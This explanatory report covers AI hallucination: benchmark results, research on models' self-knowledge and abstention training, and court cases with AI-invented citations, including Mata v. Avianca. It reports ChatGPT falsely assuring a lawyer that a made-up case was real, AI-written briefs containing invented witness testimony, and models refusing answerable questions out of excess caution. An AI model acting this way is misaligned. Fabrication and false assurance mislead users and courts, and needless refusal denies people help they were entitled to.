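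The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is certain of its answers to 61 of 100 questions, is 60 percent sure of another 30, and has almost no idea about the last 9. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50 percent. It would then answer the first 91 questions, get 61 + 18 = 79 right and 12 wrong, and decline 9, which are the same figures as Fable 5.2's. If it also declined the 30 doubtful questions, its hallucination rate would fall to zero, but it would lose 18 correct answers and its net score would drop from 67 to 61.

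So a rate of 57 percent could mean that Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated, or that it is well calibrated but willing to answer when it is only 60 percent confident. A net score below zero is better evidence of a problem, because it means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones after being told to admit ignorance.

### Results from November 2025 to December 2026

Jackson and colleagues found that only 3 of 36 models scored above zero at launch, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that 4 of 40 models were above zero after Google's Gemini 3 Pro entered with a score of 13. Gemini 3 Pro led because it answered more questions correctly, and its hallucination rate was no lower than its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

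The launch results also showed that knowledge and caution do not increase together. Larger models were generally more accurate, but Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger models on net score because it guessed less. No model was the most reliable in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health.

Rates then fell quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 points, so OpenAI did not lower the rate simply by making the model decline more questions of every kind. Google's rate fell further, from 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared less than a year later.

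In October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, correcting ambiguous ones and adding new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, so scores from before and after the revision are still roughly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 led the revised test with 48. By December Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 67, and two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, shared the lowest rate of 4 percent.

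OpenAI's newest models are less cautious. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it fails to get at least 21 questions in 100 fully right. At a rate of 59 percent, that means at least about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with a rate of 4 percent can give at most 4, however little it knows.

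These comparisons mix effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers and can make a large difference. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reported a rate of 11 percent at Carbon's launch in October, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the launch results for high effort. At medium effort, the same model has a rate of 4 percent. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to justify a guess. But Fable 5.2 improves slightly between high and maximum effort, with accuracy rising from 77 to 79 percent and wrong answers falling from about 13 to 12 per 100.

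A very low hallucination rate is not always impressive, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from before the October revision, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B is in first place with a rate of 1 percent. Carbon's result is harder to dismiss, because at high effort it also overtook Claude Opus 5.5 for the top score on the revised test. Its rate of 11 percent and net score above 48 imply an accuracy of at least 53 percent and at most about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

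Some details of the grading affect the rate. In one of the grader's worked examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but suggests two names, one of them right. This counts as "not attempted", so a model can avoid an incorrect mark by labelling a guess as a guess, which seems fair. In another, a model gives a software version as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0, and the grader must mark it incorrect even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". Some of the counted hallucinations are therefore only imprecise answers. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

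### What a model can tell about its own knowledge

The test measures models' behavior, but to decline the right questions, a model also needs some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. Researchers have been finding such signals since at least 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published that year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. They also trained models to predict, before seeing any particular answer, whether they would get a question right. Large models did fairly well at both tasks, although those predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of questions.

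Post-training can damage this ability. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the probability the model gave its chosen answers on multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after post-training. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining favours calibration. In post-training, graders may prefer confident answers to doubtful ones.

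The problem persists in newer work on small open models. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 32 percentage points. More confident answers were right more often, so confidence was a useful signal, but many wrong answers had confidence above 80 percent.

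Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers works no better. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, which gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The best overall performer, Qwen3.5-9B, had an average gap of 48 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. About half of its answers were right, which suggests that it usually reported being almost certain.

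Another approach ignores what the model says about itself and checks whether it repeats itself. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford proposed a measure called semantic entropy in *Nature*. The method draws several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share p1 of the answers has the first meaning, p2 the second and so on, then

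semantic entropy = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of zero. DeepSeek's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday each have a share of one third, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible with three answers. High entropy is a good sign that the model is making the answer up, but low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is true because, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *CalibraRL*, a model can consistently give the same wrong answer, as with the misconception about Edison and the light bulb.

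In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer questions it should decline. They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts. By default, a feature for being unable to answer is active and leads the model to decline. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default feature, and the model answers. A question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, leaves the default feature active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

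Even without interference, recognising a name can switch off the model's refusal when it lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The false answers about Kalai, who is also well known in the field, may have arisen in a similar way, though nobody has traced them.

The results of Meng and colleagues fit this account. Their benchmark includes questions that have no answer, many of them about invented people, institutions and events. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92 percent of these. It answered 48 percent of the answerable questions correctly, declined 6 percent and got about 46 percent wrong. It was much better at detecting that a subject was unfamiliar than at detecting that it lacked a fact about a real one. The grading compares strings of text, so it may mark a few correct answers as wrong, but hardly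 enough to explain the 46 percent.

Even the 92 percent may overstate how well the model recognizes what it does not know. Meng and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program to tell the two kinds of question apart. Given one of each, it ranked the unanswerable one as more suspicious 98 percent of the time, partly because words like "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were more common in the invented questions. A language model could use the same cues without assessing its own knowledge.

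### Having a signal and reporting it

An experiment by An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, shows how far apart these two things can be. A model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. An and colleagues took this list at the last token of a question, before the model had generated any part of its answer, and fitted a formula to predict whether the answer would be right:

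d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

Here x is the hidden state, and w and b are weights learned from questions the model had already answered correctly or incorrectly. A positive d predicts a correct answer, and the further d is from zero, the more confident the prediction. Values of d far from zero cleanly separated the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The two groups overlapped in a "gray zone" near zero.

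So Llama 3 8B contained usable information about its own knowledge before it began to answer, but it used that information poorly when the researchers only told it to abstain if uncertain. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its abstention score was 35 out of 100, on an F1 scale that penalizes both missed and needless refusals. An and colleagues then trained it on the quarter of the examples furthest from zero, with "I don't know" as the target where the formula predicted failure. Its abstention score rose to 74, and its score for answering questions it knew rose slightly, from 79 to 81.

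The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. On Natural Questions, the abstention score rose from 56 to 78, but the answering score fell from 61 to 54 as the model became more cautious about things it did know.

### Training models to abstain and its cost

Most recent abstention training uses rewards. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. The *CalibraRL* method changes this scoring in two ways. It penalizes wrong answers more when the model was more confident, so an error at 90 percent confidence loses about 1.41 points and one at 40 percent loses 1.08. It also bases the reward for abstaining on the model's other attempts at the same question. If three other attempts were all wrong, "I don't know" earns about 0.44 points, and if all three were right, it loses 0.44.

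The next table shows how this kind of training changed Llama 3 8B's results on Natural Questions, calculated from the scores in *CalibraRL*. Every version of the model received the same five Wikipedia passages with each question.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain if unsure, no training | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 49% | 50% | 0% |
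| Training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| *CalibraRL* training | 27% | 12% | 61% |

Compared with the untrained model, *CalibraRL* removed two thirds of the wrong answers and lost only about one right answer in a hundred. Compared with the model that learned to answer everything, it avoided 38 wrong answers per hundred questions but lost 23 right ones. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, it did almost no better than the simpler 1, 0 and −1 rewards, with both versions scoring about 14. The refinements mostly made this model more cautious. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the same score by about 5 points on average across three sets of questions.

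Models seem to lose fewer correct answers by abstaining in mathematics. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the 2023 survey's) trained models to work through a problem, judge whether the draft answer was reliable, and then answer or decline. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained Qwen2.5-7B got 85 percent right and 9 percent wrong, and declined 6 percent. A version with the same self-checking but no reward for abstaining also got 85 percent right, but got the other 15 percent wrong. The likely explanation is that a written calculation gives the model something to check, whereas it has no working to check when it names the county in an Arkansas farm dispute. This is uncertain because the two studies used different models and methods.

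Even here, some refusals were unnecessary. Across four sets of questions in *REIN*, between 17 and 22 percent of refusals concerned questions that the model could answer correctly at least once in 64 attempts. One correct answer in 64 is a lenient standard, so many of these refusals may have been sensible. The opposite error was more common, with the model answering 27 to 34 percent of the questions it never got right in 64 attempts.

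Training with three rounds of self-checking instead of one reduced the share of wrong drafts that the model judged reliable from 11 to 6 percent, but it also reduced the share of all questions the model got right from 85 to 78 percent. Qwen3-8B is a more extreme example of excess caution. In *Know2Guess*, it declined every unanswerable question but also 36 percent of the answerable ones. Its excess caution would not have shown up in a test made only of unanswerable questions, where it would have scored perfectly.

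Developers now have at least one reason to get this balance right, because AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Two thirds of that share is for accuracy and one third is for a low hallucination rate.

### How far models can mark their limits

Language models can now say "I don't know", which many rarely did in 2025. When the prompt invites it to, Gemini 4 Argon declines or partly answers 96 percent of the hard questions that it can't get fully right. It answers the other 4 percent wrongly, down from 88 percent in an earlier generation of the same company's models. The drop suggests that much of the earlier guessing came from how developers trained the models, not from a fixed inability to detect missing knowledge.

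The fact that a model answers a question still doesn't mean the answer is reliable. Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers look like its 79 right ones. The evidence on stated confidence gives little reason to think that asking "Are you sure?" would separate them, though that evidence comes from small open models. Semantic entropy or a reading of the model's hidden state might separate them, but ordinary users don't see either.

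The test also gives the model unusually favourable conditions. The model has to supply only one fact at a time and is reminded that it may abstain. Someone who asks for a ten-page memo gives no such reminder, and the model would have to mark each of perhaps a hundred facts separately. We can't infer from a low rate on AA-Omniscience whether it would do so.

Abstention also suits some kinds of error much better than others. A fabricated fact usually fills a gap in the model's knowledge, which can show up, for example, as answers that change from one attempt to the next. A logic error may involve no missing fact, so the model has to find the flaw in its own reasoning, as *REIN* trains it to do. Data-driven bias is the hardest case. A model that has learned the false claim that Black patients have naturally weaker lungs may repeat it consistently and with high confidence, and every measure of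 uncertainty described here could then rate the answer as known.

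## Mata v. Avianca and the invented court cases that followed

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal research services. ChatGPT had made up the case and five others that Schwartz's firm had cited to a federal court in *Mata v. Avianca*. The fullest account is the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

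### How the fake opinions reached the court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

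Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it produced a general argument without any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. None of these prompts allowed for the possibility that no court had ruled that way. This fits the conjecture that models invent references partly because people ask for works that don't exist.

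The opinions looked roughly right, with docket numbers, quotations and the names of real judges, but their contents were much worse. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, then turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. It breaks off without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as precedent.

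Some of the cases that *Varghese* cites are also invented, while others are real but irrelevant to the point they are cited for. For example, it cites *Begier v. IRS*, a Supreme Court decision, for the rule that bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the debtor, which *Begier* does not discuss. Somebody who looked up only that name would have found a real case and might have stopped checking.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but did not check any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court in a reply that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court could not find the cases either and ordered LoDuca to file copies. He filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The firm first admitted the truth on 25 May, ten weeks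 after Avianca raised the problem.

By then Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He gave two accounts of his question to ChatGPT. In May he presented its answer as an assurance that had misled him, but in June he said he had already suspected the case was fake and the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change in his account as evidence of bad faith.

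Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion. He penalized them mainly for what they did after the warnings. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply or the court's orders.

The fake cases kept turning up after they were exposed. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of them as authorities in their brief, though they caught the mistake themselves. Castel attached *Varghese* to the order as an example, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text into their databases, with links to more fake cases. Within days they replaced the text with an image that had no searchable text or links.

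### Counting the cases

*Mata* was the first such case to become famous, but similar cases came before it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a Maine ruling from eight days earlier, dismissing the complaint of a plaintiff without a lawyer who had relied on invented cases. A court in Western Australia had found fictitious authorities in an appeal that May.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started this database in April 2025 because there was little data on how common the problem was. The table combines five published totals. The last column is calculated from them.

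| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The June total comes from eDiscovery Today (2025), the October figure from the legal data company Vaquill AI, and the December total from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

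Charlotin includes a decision if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented content, usually a fake citation. A few entries are judgement calls, where one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it. Many of the cases end in no more than a warning. Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October and found that only 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

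The true number of affected filings must be higher. A fake citation enters the database only if its author misses it, somebody else notices it, a court mentions it in writing, and Charlotin finds the decision. A case that settles before anyone checks the citations will not appear. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions with a warning about fake citations on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

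The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The count depends on three unknown quantities:

cases counted = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that reach the database

The number of cases in the database can rise even while the share of AI-written filings that contain invented material falls. Suppose that in one year people file 100,000 documents written with AI, 2 percent contain invented material, and 5 percent of those reach the database. That makes 100 cases. If the next year there are 400,000 documents, 1 percent contain invented material, and 10 percent of those reach the database, the count rises to 400. These figures are hypothetical, but use of AI has certainly grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96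 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

The quarterly count has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Part of the apparent fall is probably due to cases being added late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 712 in late December 2025. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for recent quarters will grow in the same way.

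Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible, since lawyers are probably not using AI less. But errors may also have become harder to notice. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit), Elrod (2026) observes that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A search for the case name won't catch these, so a smaller share of them may reach the database.

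### Which lawyers get caught

Of the 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885, or 59 percent, that involved people representing themselves. Entries involving US lawyers have also grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

For the Stanford analysis *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. They came from 129 firms or public offices, 90 percent of which were either lawyers practising alone (65) or firms of up to 25 lawyers (51). Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of cases and the defendant in 31 percent.

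Schwartz and LoDuca fit this profile. A small firm may not pay for a full research service and has fewer people to check a brief. Small firms make up 90 percent of those caught, but that figure doesn't measure the risk at a small firm. To compare risks, we would need to know how many briefs small and large firms file, and how many they write with AI. Large firms might also catch more of their errors before filing, or settle more quietly when an opponent finds one.

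Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share partly reflects how many people use it. Six named AI tools from Westlaw, so paying for a specialist service did not always prevent the problem.

Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one appeared in four within 30 days. Ignorance does not easily explain these repeat cases, since a lawyer whom a judge has already confronted about fake citations knows that AI can invent them. Pfefferkorn points to overwork and lack of support, which would explain why a lawyer might know the risk and still not check the citations.

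### Harm to clients and opponents

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with one of the most serious cases. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, filed a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT. The brief contained testimony from people who did not exist.

Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists details from the court's order. The brief, filed for a man appealing a murder conviction, included four invented witnesses, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people. Some of that testimony was damaging to the client, including a claim that he had threatened one of them. Aarons, his lawyer, admitted that he had not checked the brief before filing it and had not told his client about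 the errors.

These inventions were also harder to catch than *Varghese*. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, but a reader has to go through the trial record to find out that an officer never testified. Inventing such testimony is a failure of faithfulness to that record. The brief also misrepresented two real New Mexico decisions.

The court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It found that he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client".

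Fake citations also make work for opposing lawyers, who have to search for cases that don't exist. The search is tedious because a case missing from one database may still be real. A court in Illinois ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found their fake citations. Judges also complain about the lost time. One in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for hunting down AI errors. The lawyer's brief in that case cited only one real decision, which the other side had already supplied.

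The harm from invented cases can be hard to separate from the harm of other bad lawyering. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four invented cases in a client's suit against the city of Cleveland. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), a federal judge told Wilson to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. Her client, a security company, also faced possible contempt, but the judge decided against it.

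However, Wilson also owed a couple $625,000 for malpractice in a dispute over a roof, which did not involve AI. The suspension covered her conduct in several matters, so it doesn't show that four fake citations alone would end a lawyer's career in Ohio.

People without lawyers risk losing their own cases, as the plaintiff in Maine did. They often turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know that it can make up cases. Some would have lost anyway. The Australian court that found the fictitious authorities saw no merit in the rest of the appeal.

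### Fabricated cases in judges' own orders

A fake case does the most damage when the judge believes it is real. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, set aside a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. American judges often ask the winning side to do this, so an invented case can end up in a ruling if the judge signs without checking. The husband's lawyer then defended the order on appeal with more invented citations, and the appeals court fined her $2,500.

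The wife got the order overturned only because she appealed. Someone who could not afford an appeal would have been bound by a ruling based partly on invented cases.

The next month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate's judiciary committee, publicly challenged them over the rulings, Bloomberg Law notes. The judges replied that their staff had used AI, ChatGPT in New Jersey and Perplexity in Mississippi, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks. The errors began in the judges' own offices, not with lawyers misleading the court, so the opposing party had no chance to challenge them before the ruling.

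Publishing a false ruling could mislead later courts, since lawyers cite judges' reasoning as authority. But UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the best-known fake, and it did so as a warning in a decision disciplining another lawyer. Most other invented cases get far less publicity, and Westlaw and Lexis can only label those they know about.

### Fines, suspensions and the English approach

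American courts have no standard penalty for citing invented cases. The table compares seven cases. Details of the Colorado, Oregon and Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) cases come from Vaquill AI.

| Case | What the lawyers did once the problem emerged | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | Stood by the cases and filed fake excerpts | $5,000 and letters to the client and judges |
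| *Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Blamed a legal intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they supported | $110,204, the largest amount for a US lawyer in the October data |
| *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Left AI out of the first explanation | $2,500 |
| *Lnu*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
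| *Sandoval*, New Mexico, 2026 | Showed no remorse, according to the court | $5,000, contempt and referral for discipline |
| Wilson, Ohio, 2025–26 | Filed 1,395 pages without the four cases | $7,500, then indefinite suspension with other violations |

The amounts bear little relation to how much the lawyers made up. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, but ordered the lawyer to pay half as much as in *Mata*. In all seven cases, the lawyers responded badly to being caught, and several of the courts wrote that an honest response would have earned a lighter penalty. However, these are some of the best-known cases, and a lawyer who apologises at once is less likely to make the news.

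Other courts have removed the lawyer from the case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Judges tend to be gentler with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved people without lawyers, none of whom received a large fine.

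In June 2025, the English High Court ruled on two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a housing claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who did this in future could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

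The *Ayinde* court also held that guidance alone was not enough. The people who run law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it, and courts would ask about those steps if the problem came up again. The *Mata* sanction also covered the firm, but *Ayinde* requires managers to act before anything goes wrong.

The ruling did not end the problem in England. Lee (2026), a barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and by October 2026 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed incidents. Lee attributes 64 percent of them to people representing themselves and 18 percent to lawyers. *Ayinde* could therefore have prevented only a minority of them, because its instructions to managers don't apply to people who represent themselves.

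But they should have reached the Crown Prosecution Service. In autumn 2026 a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes *The Guardian*, which understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, she may not have meant to use a chatbot.

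### Whether existing duties are enough

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document with it to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. The court published the proposal, received 13 comments and dropped it. Many commenters argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court agreed.

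They had a good point. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, already certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in law. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury without looking up any of the cases it cited. A second declaration about AI would probably not have made him more careful. Pfefferkorn, who favours making lawyers declare that they understand the risks, expects some of them to sign and still file invented cases.

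In February 2026, though, the same court dealt with *Fletcher*, in which the brief's author had cited an earlier decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had upheld the award. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" despite years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison had hoped that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, a hope he later called naive (Willison, 2025).

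The rising count is limited evidence against the existing rules, because it would have risen even with a constant error rate as more lawyers took up AI. The fall in 2026 doesn't show that the rules work either, since Charlotin attributes it mostly to technical causes. A better test, which is still missing, would compare the number of fake citations per thousand filings in similar courts with and without a certification rule. Florida could provide part of that comparison. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the state's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

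The existing duties give judges enough power to punish, and judges used it in the Ohio and New Mexico cases. The weak point is the chance of getting caught. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, Vaquill AI found a payment in only 158, with a median of $3,000. If one tainted filing in 50 reached the database (an invented figure) and the median payment were typical, the average cost per tainted filing would be about $16, less than the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time. Embarrassment and the small risk of suspension add a lot to the deterrent, but a tired lawyer with a deadline may not think about either.

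Certification may be more useful for people without lawyers than for lawyers, although the debate is usually about lawyers. A lawyer in 2026 should know that AI invents cases, but someone filing a first lawsuit may not. A checkbox beside a plain warning would tell them before they file. It would not give them a way to check their cases, but there are free databases of court decisions, some of which Schwartz knew about in 2023.

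Courts could also check new filings for fake cases themselves. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, builds free tools that compare citations with real court records. Such a check would have flagged *Varghese* before Avianca's lawyers had to look for it. This seems better than asking filers for another promise, because it doesn't depend on their care or honesty.

It would not have found the invented witnesses in New Mexico, or the decision in *Fletcher* that upheld the award it supposedly reversed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who filed a corrected brief the day after opponents complained about made-up quotations. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Even if every case in such a brief is real, somebody still has to read them to find out that they don't support the argument.

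## Legal research tools that search real cases and still err

By early 2024, the companies behind Westlaw and LexisNexis were selling AI tools that search real legal documents before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that they hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. In nearly all the errors the researchers published, the cited cases were real, but the tool was wrong about what the court had decided or whether the decision still stood.

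### How the study judged an answer

The researchers registered 202 questions in March 2024, before the test, so they could not later pick only questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

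Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides and similar articles by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered without searching any documents.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They first asked whether it was correct, and if it was, whether its citations supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

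- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is correct and grounded.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded.
- "Yes", with no citation, is correct but ungrounded.
- "No" is incorrect, whatever it cites.

An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Ungrounded answers and refusals count as incomplete. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85 percent of the time.

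| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, but the comparison may overstate the legal tools' advantage because GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages the model from declining to answer.

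Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it left most questions without a full answer. Among complete answers, 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with 44 percent of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

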